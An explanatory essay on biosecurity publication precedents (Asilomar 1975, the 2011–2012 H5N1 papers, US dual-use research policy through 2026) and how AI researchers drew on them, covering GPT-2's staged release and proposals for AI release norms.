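# Biosecurity precedents for AI publication norms: Asilomar 1975, the H5N1 papers and dual-use research policy

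## Publication norms and what the 1975 Asilomar conference restrained

Publication norms are a research field's shared expectations about what to release, when, to whom and in how much detail. Most sciences default to full and early release so that other researchers can check results and build on them. That default is riskier for dual-use research, which is done for good ends but could also help someone cause harm. For example, a method for finding software flaws helps both the engineers who repair them and the criminals who exploit them. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have argued since 2018 about whether and how to hold such work back. Many of them look to biology, where scientists, journals and governments have dealt with dangerous research for half a century. They most often cite the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, the 2011–2012 dispute over two papers on the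 H5N1 bird-flu virus, and the US policy on dual-use research that followed.

A precedent can guide AI only if it restrained something comparable, by means that are also available for AI. To judge this, it helps to know what people restrained, at what stage of the research they stepped in, who decided, and what made everyone else comply. They might have barred an experiment or only the publication of its results, and they might have relied on a request from colleagues or a condition on a grant.

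### From one experiment to a moratorium

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have assembled from different organisms. In the early 1970s Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University was learning to make it with SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours. Janet Mertz, a graduate student there, planned to copy SV40 genes inside *E. coli*, a bacterium common in laboratories and in the human gut. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) reconstructs what followed. Mertz described the plan at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in 1971. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, feared that the altered bacteria would escape and spread a cancer-causing gene among people, and he contacted Berg to insist that the work stop. Mertz dropped the project, and Berg, who at first saw no real danger, held off after consulting colleagues. The National Library of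 Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* states that Berg had never planned to put the hybrid molecules into bacteria, but this is hard to reconcile with Mertz's own account, which Yi quotes.

The worry spread in June 1973, when the biochemist Herbert Boyer told a conference in New Hampshire about an enzyme that made it far easier to splice DNA from different organisms. As Cassata and de Chadarevian recount in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (2025), the meeting's two chairs wrote to the US National Academy of Sciences to warn of hybrids with unpredictable properties, and the Academy asked Berg to form a committee. Its eleven members included Boyer and James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure. In July 1974 they published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), which historians call the Berg letter. In it they asked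 scientists throughout the world to join a voluntary moratorium, an agreed temporary halt, on two types of experiment:

- building new plasmids (small rings of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria) that might give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have;
- joining DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids or other self-copying DNA.

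The committee asked scientists who wanted to link animal DNA to bacterial DNA only to weigh their plans carefully. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI safety, includes an explanation from David Baltimore, one of the signatories. He said the choice was tactical, because the case against such experiments was vaguer and a hard line on them would have made the whole letter harder to accept. The signatories also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee, and they called for an international meeting. They conceded that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

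The request relied only on the standing of the people who signed it and their promise to stop too. Scientists still universally observed the moratorium, though many disliked it, according to Berg and Singer's *The recombinant DNA controversy* (1995). Some Europeans suspected a trick. Charles Weissmann, a molecular biologist in Zürich, recalled a colleague's complaint that the Americans had collected the first interesting results and were now running a "closed shop".

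### Four levels of containment

The international meeting took place on 24–27 February 1975 at the Asilomar Conference Center in Pacific Grove, California. In *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues counted 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the press. Excluding the press leaves 134, close to the figure of about 140 in many accounts. Invitations went to people the session chairs had picked, people doing or planning recombinant work, and experts on its hazards. The organisers did not seek official government delegates.

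According to Grace, the organisers hoped to avoid a vote on their draft because they thought they would lose it. One of them, the Cambridge biologist Sydney Brenner, then asked for a show of hands, and no more than five or six people voted against any part of the text. Berg thought that a session on the last evening had changed people's minds. In that session, a law professor, Roger Dworkin, told the scientists what they might owe if their experiments hurt someone. Stanley Cohen, a pioneer of the technique who voted against the organisers, said that people with contrary views had been afraid to speak.

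Berg and the four other organisers then revised the text and published it as the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975). Its central principle is that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. Physical containment means rooms, equipment and working habits that keep an organism in. Biological containment means using bacteria, and carriers of foreign DNA, that are too weak to live or spread outside the laboratory. The organisers combined the two in four levels:

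| Level of risk | Kind of experiment | Physical containment | Biological containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards are measurable and small, as with bacteria that swap genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | No special requirement |
| Low | New organisms that should not be more harmful or harder to treat | No mouth pipetting, access for staff only, safety cabinets for work that creates aerosols | Existing carriers allowed until safer ones arrive |
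| Moderate | A significant potential for disease or ecological damage; most cloning of DNA from warm-blooded animals | Gloves, filtered vacuum lines, negative air pressure | Hosts and carriers that multiply poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Potentially severe harm to staff or the public | Airlocks, showers on exit, treatment of exhaust air and waste | Rigorously tested hosts and carriers whose growth stays inside the laboratory |

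Biologists now call such grades of laboratory containment biosafety levels. The organisers wanted scientists to defer the experiments that fell outside the scheme: cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of a culture that could make harmful products. The deferrals applied only to the hosts and facilities then available, so they could be lifted once containment improved, and the organisers expected to loosen the other rules as evidence came in. Guttinger (2017), in *Trust in Science*, attributes the success of the halt to this reliance on containment. Researchers could study the hazard in a closed space without exposing anyone to it, and so gather the evidence needed to relax the rules.

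The organisers, a committee of volunteers, could only urge individual scientists to follow their proposals. Within two years, the power to restrain research had passed to the NIH, which issued its own guidelines in mid-1976. These set four physical levels, P1 to P4, and three biological ones, EK1 to EK3. At EK2, a laboratory had to use a strain of *E. coli* so weakened that on average one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside; at EK3, it had to confirm the strain's safety by feeding it to animals. The guidelines were not law, but the National Library of Medicine explains that the NIH funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects and could withdraw its support. Baltimore told Grace that the agency then supplied more than 90% of research money, that private funders adopted its rules, and that companies followed them voluntarily. Not every laboratory complied, and Yi cites a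 breach at the University of California, San Francisco, during the race to clone the insulin gene.

### Experiments, not papers

The Berg committee and the Asilomar organisers called for limits on experiments but left scientists free to publish the results of any that were permitted. The Berg letter even cites the papers in which Cohen, Boyer and others reported their splicing work. The Asilomar participants went further towards openness by agreeing to give improved hosts and carriers freely to all interested investigators, and the organisers recommended training courses for laboratories new to the methods.

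The organisers did limit publication of the debate itself. They published no proceedings and asked the Academy to forbid copying of the audio tapes, because they had promised participants that the recordings would serve only as an archive. Journalists agreed to print nothing until the meeting was over. These limits protected frank discussion but did not withhold any scientific results.

Time's *Doomsday* treats a 1939 appeal as the nearest parallel to the Berg letter. In that appeal, a handful of physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data. Both appeals were rare acts of self-restraint, but the physicists wanted to keep information from spreading and the biologists wanted to keep organisms from escaping, a distinction that retellings easily lose.

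The biologists at Asilomar restricted experiments rather than publication because they feared accidents. An accident with a new microbe can happen only where the microbe exists, so scientists can deal with that danger by deferring the experiment or doing it in a contained laboratory. These precautions don't prevent deliberate misuse, because a published method can help an attacker however careful the laboratory that developed it.

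The organisers knew about misuse and deliberately left it out. Baltimore announced at the opening session that military uses and human genetic engineering were not on the agenda. Accounts of the reasons differ somewhat. In a letter to the US arms control agency that May, Baltimore (1975) wrote that the organisers had been more concerned about the public health consequences of current research. Berg told Grace decades later that the participants felt they had no control over germ warfare and were not the right people to worry about it. The South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) reports that they called the matter settled by the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons. If they did, they were less sure than they sounded, because Baltimore asked in his letter whether the treaty covered recombinant DNA.

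The conference's working group on plasmids wrote that military applications were perhaps the greatest hazard of altered microbes and urged a ban by treaty, but the published summary does not mention weapons. After the Soviet Union fell, it emerged that recombinant techniques had been used to engineer bioweapons. George Church, a Harvard geneticist, told Grace that the participants should have been thinking about intentional abuse. Baltimore suggested in 2015 that a conference like Asilomar might help decide which influenza research to publish, so he evidently did not think the original had answered that question.

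### Disputed success

Grace investigated whether Asilomar deserves its reputation as a case of scientists heading off a danger in time. According to MIRI's summary of the findings, the dangers that prompted the conference "turned out to be effectively nonexistent", and experts still disagree about whether the scientists of 1975 should have known. The guidelines did improve laboratory safety among biochemists new to microbes, who had been pipetting by mouth and pouring live cultures down the drain. But if there was no disaster to prevent, fifty years without one doesn't show whether the precautions would have stopped a real hazard. Church and colleagues later found that disabled *E. coli* could live on the contents of ordinary *E. coli* that had broken open, which would make the disabled bacteria a weaker barrier than people believed.

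Grace also judged that the conference plausibly averted regulation, but the causal link is weak. Newspapers that had paid little attention to recombinant DNA ran scare headlines after Asilomar, as Time reported, and Senator Edward Kennedy opened hearings two months later. New York's legislature passed a restrictive bill, which the governor vetoed in 1977 after intense lobbying by biologists. Kennedy's bill to create a national commission like those that governed atomic energy died in a House committee, partly because two of the chairmen involved disliked each other, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015). Berg came to think that money had decided the outcome, because Congress lost interest in a ban once the biotechnology company Genentech had appeared and sold shares.

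*Taking responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2025) places the conference's legacy in its model of scientists governing themselves, more than in its rules. Later organisers have copied that model, including those of a 2017 conference on AI. Critics have attacked it from the start. Kennedy, quoted in Stilgoe (2023), called the scientists' effort commendable but inadequate, because the issues went far beyond their technical competence: "they were making public policy. And they were making it in private." *Parthasarathy speaks at AAAS Annual meeting about Asilomar's legacy* (Ford School of Public Policy, 2025) reports a talk by Shobita Parthasarathy, who directs the science and technology policy programme at the University of Michigan's Ford School. She argued that the conference taught scientists to treat technical knowledge as the way to resolve a controversy. In her account, because only scientists attended,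 they discussed environmental and workplace risks but neglected ethics, the concentration of agriculture and the privatisation of public goods, and public trust in science has suffered as a result.

Both critics overstate how closed the meeting was, since lawyers spoke and 21 journalists attended. Their criticism of who made the decision is stronger, because the organisers chose most of the voters from the people whose work was at stake and wrote the final text themselves.

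Berg and Singer, who had helped to organise the conference, defended it twenty years later. They wrote that the agenda was deliberately narrow because time was short and it was premature to consider applications that were speculative and not imminent. They argued that scientists, by speaking openly about the risks, had helped to build public consensus for a measured approach and had avoided restrictive national legislation. Officials could then start with strict guidelines and relax them as knowledge grew, whereas other regulators often keep strict rules long after a risk has proved minimal. They added that millions of experiments had produced no documented hazard to public health. The quick relaxation of the NIH guidelines supports their point about flexibility. Their justification for the narrow agenda is weaker, at least for commercial applications, because Stanford filed for a patent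 on the basic technique in November 1974, three months before the conference, and Yi found that Berg already knew of the plan.

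## The H5N1 papers and US policy on dual-use research of concern

Deliberate misuse, which the Asilomar organisers had kept off their agenda, became the main worry about biology in 2001. That autumn someone posted anthrax to two US senators and several news organisations. Earlier in the year, Australian researchers had reported accidentally making a strain of mousepox that killed even vaccinated mice. A US National Research Council committee under the geneticist Gerald Fink studied how to keep such work from helping an attacker. Its 2004 report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (usually called the Fink report), named seven kinds of experiment that scientists should discuss with informed colleagues before doing them or publishing them in full. The report also led the government to set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), according to *Context on In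 Silico Research and Biosecurity* (2025), the National Academies' record of a workshop on computational biology. The board advises the government on dual-use biology but cannot itself block a paper.

### Seven kinds of experiment

In 2007 the NSABB defined dual-use research of concern (DURC) as life-science research that can reasonably be expected to yield knowledge, products or technologies that someone could directly misapply, with serious and wide consequences for public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. The word "directly" keeps the category small, since almost any result in microbiology might help an attacker indirectly.

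The board also reworked Fink's list. It merged drug resistance with evasion of detection, and transmissibility with weaponisation, and it added the last two items below. An experiment is on the list if it could:

- make a pathogen or toxin more harmful;
- weaken immunity to it or make a vaccine less effective;
- help it to resist treatment or escape detection;
- make it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
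- change which species or tissues it infects;
- make people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- create a new pathogen, or recreate one that no longer exists in nature.

"Dual use" has an older meaning in export control, where it describes goods with both civilian and military uses, such as fermenters that can produce vaccines or biological weapons. Officials can license the sale of a fermenter, but DURC concerns knowledge, which an attacker can get from a journal without buying anything.

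DURC also differs from gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties. Most gain-of-function experiments are harmless, such as altering bacteria to make insulin. Some DURC adds no new function. In 2005, for example, scientists rebuilt the 1918 influenza virus, without strengthening it, to learn why it had been so deadly. The NSABB reviewed that work and unanimously recommended full publication.

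### Two papers on bird flu

The H5N1 virus rarely infects people, but about 60% of the 602 human cases that the World Health Organization (WHO) had counted by April 2012 were fatal. The virus does not spread easily from person to person, and two groups with US government funding wanted to know whether it could gain the ability to do so. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam showed that a modified H5N1 virus could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group in Wisconsin independently showed the same for a different modified virus.

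*Between Publishing and Perishing?*, Tu's 2012 account for the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, describes the dispute over the two papers. On 20 December 2011 the NSABB announced that the benefits of the work did not outweigh the risks. It advised *Science* and *Nature* to redact the papers, publishing the conclusions but leaving out key methods needed to repeat the work. Only people with a legitimate need for those details would receive them. John Holdren, President Obama's science adviser, later confirmed that the board had never before advised against publishing information from a paper.

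Fouchier and Kawaoka at first accepted the advice. On 20 January 2012 they and about 40 other flu researchers agreed to stop work on such viruses for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. In February the WHO convened a group of prominent virologists and one bioethicist, who called for full publication. As at Asilomar, people from the field under scrutiny dominated the meeting.

The US health department then asked the NSABB to review the papers again. On 30 March, after reading revised manuscripts, the board voted unanimously in favour of publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 in favour of publishing Fouchier's. One member alleged that the NIH, which manages the board, had stacked the briefings with speakers who favoured publication. The department accepted the board's advice in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

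Supporters of publication argued that a transmissible H5N1 virus might evolve naturally anyway, so ignorance was the greater danger. If laboratories knew which genetic changes made the virus transmissible, they could look for them in samples from birds and patients, and vaccine developers could start sooner. Opponents feared that a laboratory might release such a virus by accident or that a terrorist might copy it. Some, including Richard Ebright of Rutgers University, wanted the research itself to end.

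Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University made a more recent case for openness at the National Academies workshop, where she said that scientists know too little about the H5N1 virus now circulating in birds and cows because research on it has been so hard to do. Her example counts against limits on experiments more than against redaction, because flu researchers have had both 2012 papers in full for more than a decade and the gaps in knowledge remain.

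### Why redaction failed

No one carried out the plan to redact the H5N1 papers because there was no workable way to do it. The editors-in-chief of both journals said they did not know how to give the withheld details only to legitimate scientists. Tu points out that hundreds of scientists in many countries would have qualified, and that it was unclear who had the authority to choose them.

Tu also doubts that vetting would have stopped the most dangerous readers. Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI identified as the sender of the anthrax letters, had spent decades on anthrax research in US government laboratories and could easily have claimed a legitimate need. A secret weapons programme run from a national laboratory could have done the same. Vetting would miss expert insiders like these, but it may still keep out many other people.

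US policy had no category between open and classified research. In 1982 a National Academies committee considered whether published physics was helping Soviet missile builders and concluded that open scientific achievement protected the country better than secrecy. President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189) of 1985 followed the same reasoning. It directs that fundamental research stay unrestricted as far as possible and that the government classify anything it needs to control. Tu argues that the NSABB stepped outside this policy by recommending restricted access without classification. The Fink report had warned against such a category, "sensitive but unclassified", because its vagueness would deter scientists from biodefence work. NSDD-189 binds the government but left authors and editors free to cut their own papers. Under the directive, officials could ask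 for redactions but had no ready way to compel them.

The Dutch government did have the power to hold up Fouchier's paper, even though American advisers and the WHO group had cleared it. In April 2012 it told him that publishing without an export licence would break the law, because Dutch export controls cover knowledge as well as goods. Officials normally exempt basic research but declined to exempt this paper. Fouchier faced up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000. He first said he would ignore the demand, then applied for a licence and received it.

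The review also came too late. Scientists talk about their work as they do it, and by December 2011 many people outside the two laboratories already knew the methods and results. Ebright called controls at the publication stage "utterly futile". Michael Imperiale, a founding member of the NSABB, says in the National Academies' *Potential Solutions and Considerations for Implementation* (2025), from the same workshop, that the publication stage is "way too late in the process".

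### Oversight moves to funding

US officials drew the same conclusion and began to review research before it started. They relied on the government's power as a funder, as the NIH had done with recombinant DNA.

| Date | Measure | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | Federal DURC policy | Funding agencies check their projects on 15 listed pathogens and toxins for the seven effects |
| September 2014 | Institutional DURC policy | Universities and other institutions with federal money must check for the same effects |
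| October 2014 | Funding pause | The government stops new grants for gain-of-function work that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous |
| 2017 | Framework for potential pandemic pathogens | Health officials review work likely to enhance such pathogens before funding it; the NIH lifts the pause in December |
| May 2024 | Combined policy on DURC and pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential | One system replaces the earlier policies and covers many more pathogens, with effect from 6 May 2025 |
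| 5 May 2025 | Executive Order 14292 | President Trump suspends federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function research and orders a new policy within 120 days |
| 20 July 2026 | Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research | The government bans federal funding of such research and replaces all the policies above |

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced the earlier policies more than ten months after the order's deadline. It keeps the old DURC list almost word for word. Experiments on the list previously got extra review, but federal agencies now may not fund research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of the list's seven outcomes if it could also cause "significant negative societal consequences". The government calls this dangerous gain-of-function research, although the list still includes recreating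 an extinct pathogen, which doesn't necessarily add any function.

Research that only might produce such an outcome can still receive funding. The scientists and a committee at their institution must first assess the risks and plan how to avoid the banned outcomes. A single independent, government-wide body then reviews the proposal and makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days. If researchers later find that their work may meet the definition of dangerous research, they must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Violators can lose their grants and be barred from federal life-science funding for up to five years.

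The policy is less strict about publication. It states that journals "should consider" procedures for reviewing such papers, and it requires authors to describe their precautions if a journal asks. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a web page from the health department's preparedness office (ASPR), states that the government does not intend to impede publication. The ban mostly does not cover purely computational research, even when scientists use software to design new biological agents.

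US policy still does not fully cover privately funded research. Institutions that receive federal life-science money must report relevant projects funded by others, but the government concedes that it would need new legislation to stop all dangerous work.

The new system was still incomplete in late 2026. The policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance in one passage and 180 days in another, so the deadline is either 17 November 2026 or 16 January 2027. The NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the earlier date. Projects that the NIH has flagged under the 2025 order stay paused until its guidance and the review body are in place. The NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), issued in August, contains a draft biosafety policy that would cover all biohazards and replace the agency's recombinant DNA guidelines, which grew out of Asilomar.

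Scientists disagree about the ban. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter rules fear the vague wording will make it harder to tell what the government will fund. In a statement quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology warned that the policy would impede responses to future outbreaks. The complaint about wording has some basis, since the policy counts a project as potentially dangerous if experts would expect a listed outcome with "non-trivial likelihood" but gives no figure for that likelihood. The old list of 15 agents was clearer but did not cover any danger outside it.

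### What reviewers have caught

Journals still make most decisions about finished papers, and they rarely refuse one on security grounds. After the H5N1 dispute, the ASM set up a committee to give papers with DURC an extra review. Imperiale told the National Academies workshop that the society had asked authors for changes but had not yet rejected a paper over biosafety or biosecurity. That could mean that few dangerous papers arrive, that small changes are enough, or that the reviewers are lenient. Imperiale didn't say how many papers the committee had reviewed, so it's hard to tell which. He also worried that authors who face a strict journal will try others until one accepts the work.

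Valda Vinson of *Science* told the National Academies workshop that editors handle these papers case by case and "don't really have a good general solution". They have sometimes redacted papers to a limited extent. When *Science* received a paper on gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a wild population, the editor Barbara Jasny had no specific policy. She consulted several experts and federal law enforcement, then limited what the journal printed. A *Nature* editor considered the risks of a paper on making opiates in yeast and decided to withhold nothing.

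Journals can also approve work that outsiders think is reckless. In 2018 *PLOS ONE* published a paper in which David Evans's group at the University of Alberta rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA. The journal's dual-use committee had reviewed the paper before publication. Critics said it would help others recreate smallpox. US funding rules did not apply because a private company had paid for the work and a Canadian laboratory had done it.

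Many biologists now post their papers on preprint servers before any journal has reviewed them. The largest in biology, bioRxiv, screens submissions for dangerous material, though much more lightly than a journal would. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried to measure what gets through. They collected 52,713 bioRxiv preprints from 2024 and 2025 and searched the titles and abstracts for the names of dangerous agents, technical protocols and policy terms, which left 2,361. They took the 1,000 most recent and had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, score each one three times, from 0 to 5, on 17 criteria. They flagged any preprint that averaged 3 or more on at least one criterion.

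The model flagged 232 of the 1,000, including 114 on DURC criteria. These rates apply only to papers that had already matched a keyword. If the 1,000 are typical of all 2,361 matches, the model would flag about one bioRxiv preprint in 200 on DURC criteria.

Even that figure is weak evidence of danger. The team did not read methods sections, where the usable detail would be, or do a large-scale check against human experts. GPT-4.1's three runs agreed well enough for exploratory conclusions on only 8 of the 17 criteria. A second model, gpt-oss-120b, gave the keyword-matched preprints an average score of 0.19, against 1.16 from GPT-4.1, so the number of flags depends heavily on which model does the scoring. The instructions also set a low threshold. Their worked example gives a study comparing H5N1 viruses from a human, cattle and a mountain lion 4 out of 5 for altered host range, though its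 title does not suggest that anyone had altered the viruses.

Sharma and colleagues do not claim that the flagged preprints are dangerous. They propose that authors declare possible DURC when they submit, and that journals keep abstracts open but show sensitive methods only to verified researchers. Restricting methods like this is close to what the NSABB wanted in 2011, and some human genome databases already control access this way. Imperiale also cited the controls on human-subject data as a precedent for biology, but admitted, "I don't know how this kind of system would work".

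## What AI researchers took from biology

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Brundage, Avin and colleagues surveyed how criminals, terrorists and authoritarian governments might use AI. Most AI researchers at the time published freely, often with source code, and those who held something back usually did so to protect intellectual property. Brundage and colleagues asked whether researchers should also delay or withhold some findings for security reasons. They cited the debate over how much to disclose about gain-of-function research as "a model of the kind of discussion we see as healthy and necessary".

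The remark follows their warning that companies might use fear of misuse as an excuse for commercial secrecy. They also wrote that anyone who brings in restrictions from another field should give the reasons publicly so that others can judge them. They recommended the way biologists had argued, but left open whether AI should adopt any of the biologists' answers.

Brundage and colleagues listed some mechanisms to study. One was assessing a paper's risks before publication, which they described as the norm in biotechnology. That overstated the practice in biology, where the federal checks covered 15 pathogens and toxins and journal editors mostly decided case by case. Other options were to share dangerous results only with organisations that meet security standards, or to let customers use a system through a company's servers without giving them a copy. Brundage and colleagues also argued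 that a field may lose little openness if it restricts very few papers, as biotechnology does, but needs institutions to manage restrictions if they become common, as in computer security.

In a short passage of the same report, Brundage and colleagues cite Asilomar and a 1968 NATO conference on software as evidence that leading researchers can respond well to a new danger. They credit Asilomar with promoting a moratorium, but the Berg letter had called for one seven months before the 1975 meeting, which replaced the moratorium with graded containment.

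Most of their practical proposals came from computer security, as did most of the ideas in the next big debate about AI publication, according to *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020).

### GPT-2's staged release

That argument began on 14 February 2019, when the AI laboratory OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word of a text. Given an opening, it could write a page or more of coherent prose, though only about half of its attempts on familiar topics were reasonable. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that people might use such a model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or automate abuse, spam and phishing. OpenAI therefore published a paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the training data, the training code and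 the full model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it.

Miles Brundage and Jack Clark, who had worked on the 2018 report, helped write the announcement. OpenAI referred to biology in only one sentence, which observed that biotechnology and cybersecurity "have long had active debates about responsible publication" and expressed the hope that GPT-2 would serve as a case study for AI. OpenAI did not mention Asilomar, H5N1 or the NSABB. It called its decision "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a term from computer security.

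In May OpenAI began to describe its plan as staged release, which means releasing successively more capable versions of a model, with time between them to look for misuse. The versions differed in their number of parameters, the individual numbers among the weights:

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Released with the model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A technical paper and code for generating text |
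| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four versions, part of the training data and a simple detector of machine-written text |
| August | 774 million | A report on the release and a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector and an updated report |

Meanwhile, OpenAI gave four research institutions early access to the larger versions of GPT-2. Cornell University studied whether the model's writing fooled people, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon looked for bias in its output, and the University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could detect its text.

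*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) summarises the agreement that OpenAI drew up for such partners. A partner could not pass the model on, and had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. OpenAI could then refuse permission to publish, but only on safety grounds. The NSABB never had that power over a paper. OpenAI got it by contract because the partners wanted access to the model, much as the NIH could set rules for the laboratories it funded.

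The partners' results influenced the later releases. Cornell's researchers asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's news stories out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the next size up 6.72 and the largest 6.91. OpenAI wrote that the small difference between the two largest versions made it more inclined to release the full model. But the Middlebury team found that GPT-2, after further training on extremist writing, could generate propaganda for white supremacists, jihadists, Marxists and anarchists.

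In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its staff had monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation, and found people discussing misuse but nobody who seemed able to carry it out. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that governments and sophisticated criminals would be much harder to observe, and they knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models. The evidence also can't show whether the delay was necessary. OpenAI had kept the strongest version from the public for nine months, so a lack of visible misuse might mean that the precaution worked or that the danger was small.

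By November other groups had released larger language models, but OpenAI completed its staged release anyway, to give the field a test case of the full process. In August it had reported that the company Hugging Face, and a team from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington, had adopted similar approaches.

Critics accused OpenAI of holding back the model to generate hype. The accusation was common enough that Lowe (2019), a McGill University researcher and former OpenAI intern, made it a main topic of a long commentary, *OpenAI's GPT-2*. Whatever OpenAI's motives, media coverage of the announcement prompted early talk of misuse on forums, according to Solaiman and colleagues, who found that this talk had declined by mid-May.

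OpenAI's report draws on biology even less than the announcement did. Solaiman and colleagues don't discuss any biosecurity precedent. They come closest when they suggest vetting researchers once for access to several models on the same terms, and note that genomics researchers share data in a related way. Geneticists adopted that system to manage access to sensitive data, which has little to do with keeping a dangerous method from an attacker. OpenAI therefore took very little from biology in the most cited case of restraint in AI publishing, beyond the general idea that a field can debate what to release.

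### From biosafety to release options

A closer borrowing came in July 2019 from Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research*. They were concerned with software that generates or alters audio, video, images and text, such as programs that clone a voice. They looked for useful practices in biosafety, computer security and the review boards that protect human subjects. From biosafety they listed:

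- written procedures and staff training;
- a safety officer in each laboratory;
- buildings designed for containment;
- audits by outsiders, usually unannounced;
- safety levels matched to the danger of the microbe, and an organisation to set them.

They then asked what the equivalents would be for releasing AI research. A field would need a set of release options, guidelines for choosing among them, a way to judge each case, training, and organisations to run the process and decide who gets access. Ovadya and Whittlestone worked out the release options in detail, because they thought that a bare choice between releasing and not releasing had polarised the debate. Researchers can vary three things:

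- Content: they might release a working system, its source code, the training data, the trained model or only a paper, each in more or less detail.
- Timing: they might release at once, on a fixed date or in stages. They might also review the decision every few months, or wait for an outside event such as another group's publishing the same technique.
- Distribution: they might release to everyone, to people who ask and are approved, to members of a trusted research community, or by "release safety level".

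Under release safety levels, people and possibly organisations would apply for recognition as safe. After an audit, they could see all the material at their level. The name comes from biosafety levels, which grade laboratories and leave them free to publish. Release safety levels would grade readers, which makes them much closer to the NSABB's failed plan for redacting the H5N1 papers. Ovadya and Whittlestone, who knew that vetting was hard, noted that AI researchers were checking applicants with improvised web searches and recommended funding trials of proper vetting systems.

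Biosafety rules also deal mainly with accidents, whereas Ovadya and Whittlestone were writing about deliberate misuse. Their source on biosafety was the World Health Organization's laboratory manual, and they didn't discuss the H5N1 dispute or DURC policy, where biologists had faced the problem of misuse. Their later paper, *The tension between openness and prudence in AI research* (2019), did cite an article on the dual-use dilemma in the life sciences.

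They warned that a rule may exist in another field without being widely followed or doing any good, and they did not try to find out which of these practices worked. They also described how limits on release could fail. Someone might combine two harmless papers into something dangerous. A technology might advance in steps too small for anyone to say where the danger began. The aim of a whole line of research, such as convincing dialogue, might itself be useful for manipulating people. Some groups might ignore an agreement that others kept. Despite these problems, they thought a delay could be worthwhile if it gave people time to prepare.

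Some developers were already using some of these measures. Google reviewed research for potential abuse before sharing it. The creators of Face2Face, a program that changes the expressions of people in videos, kept their code private. Lyrebird, a voice-cloning company, made users speak set phrases to make it harder to copy someone's voice from a recording without consent.

Staged release depends on keeping the withheld version secure. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only through a hosted service and planned to release the weights later. Someone leaked them after 12 days. Ovadya and Whittlestone had compared wider access to a ratchet, because developers generally can't undo it.

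### The Partnership on AI and the advisory-board model

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation of companies, academics and civil-society groups, made the broadest use of biology. It co-hosted a discussion of publication norms with OpenAI in March 2019, and the two began a joint project in June. The Partnership's project page cites three disputes in biology: the H5N1 papers, the horsepox paper, and the 2019 call for a moratorium on heritable gene editing, which followed the birth of the first gene-edited babies in China.

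All three appear there as examples of responsible publication, but the gene-editing moratorium is more like the Berg letter, because the scientists wanted to stop a procedure, not a paper. The Partnership on AI concluded from the horsepox case only that biologists had not yet settled the question themselves. It wrote separate case studies on H5N1, *What the AI Community Can Learn From Sneezing Ferrets* (2020), and on Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws in computer processors.

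The project's main result was a white paper, Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), published that May. It makes six recommendations, two for each of three groups:

| Who should act | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Individual researchers | Report a paper's contribution, motivation, likely consequences and computing use; make it normal to discuss consequences |
| Research leaders | Review consequences earlier in a project; commend researchers who identify harmful ones |
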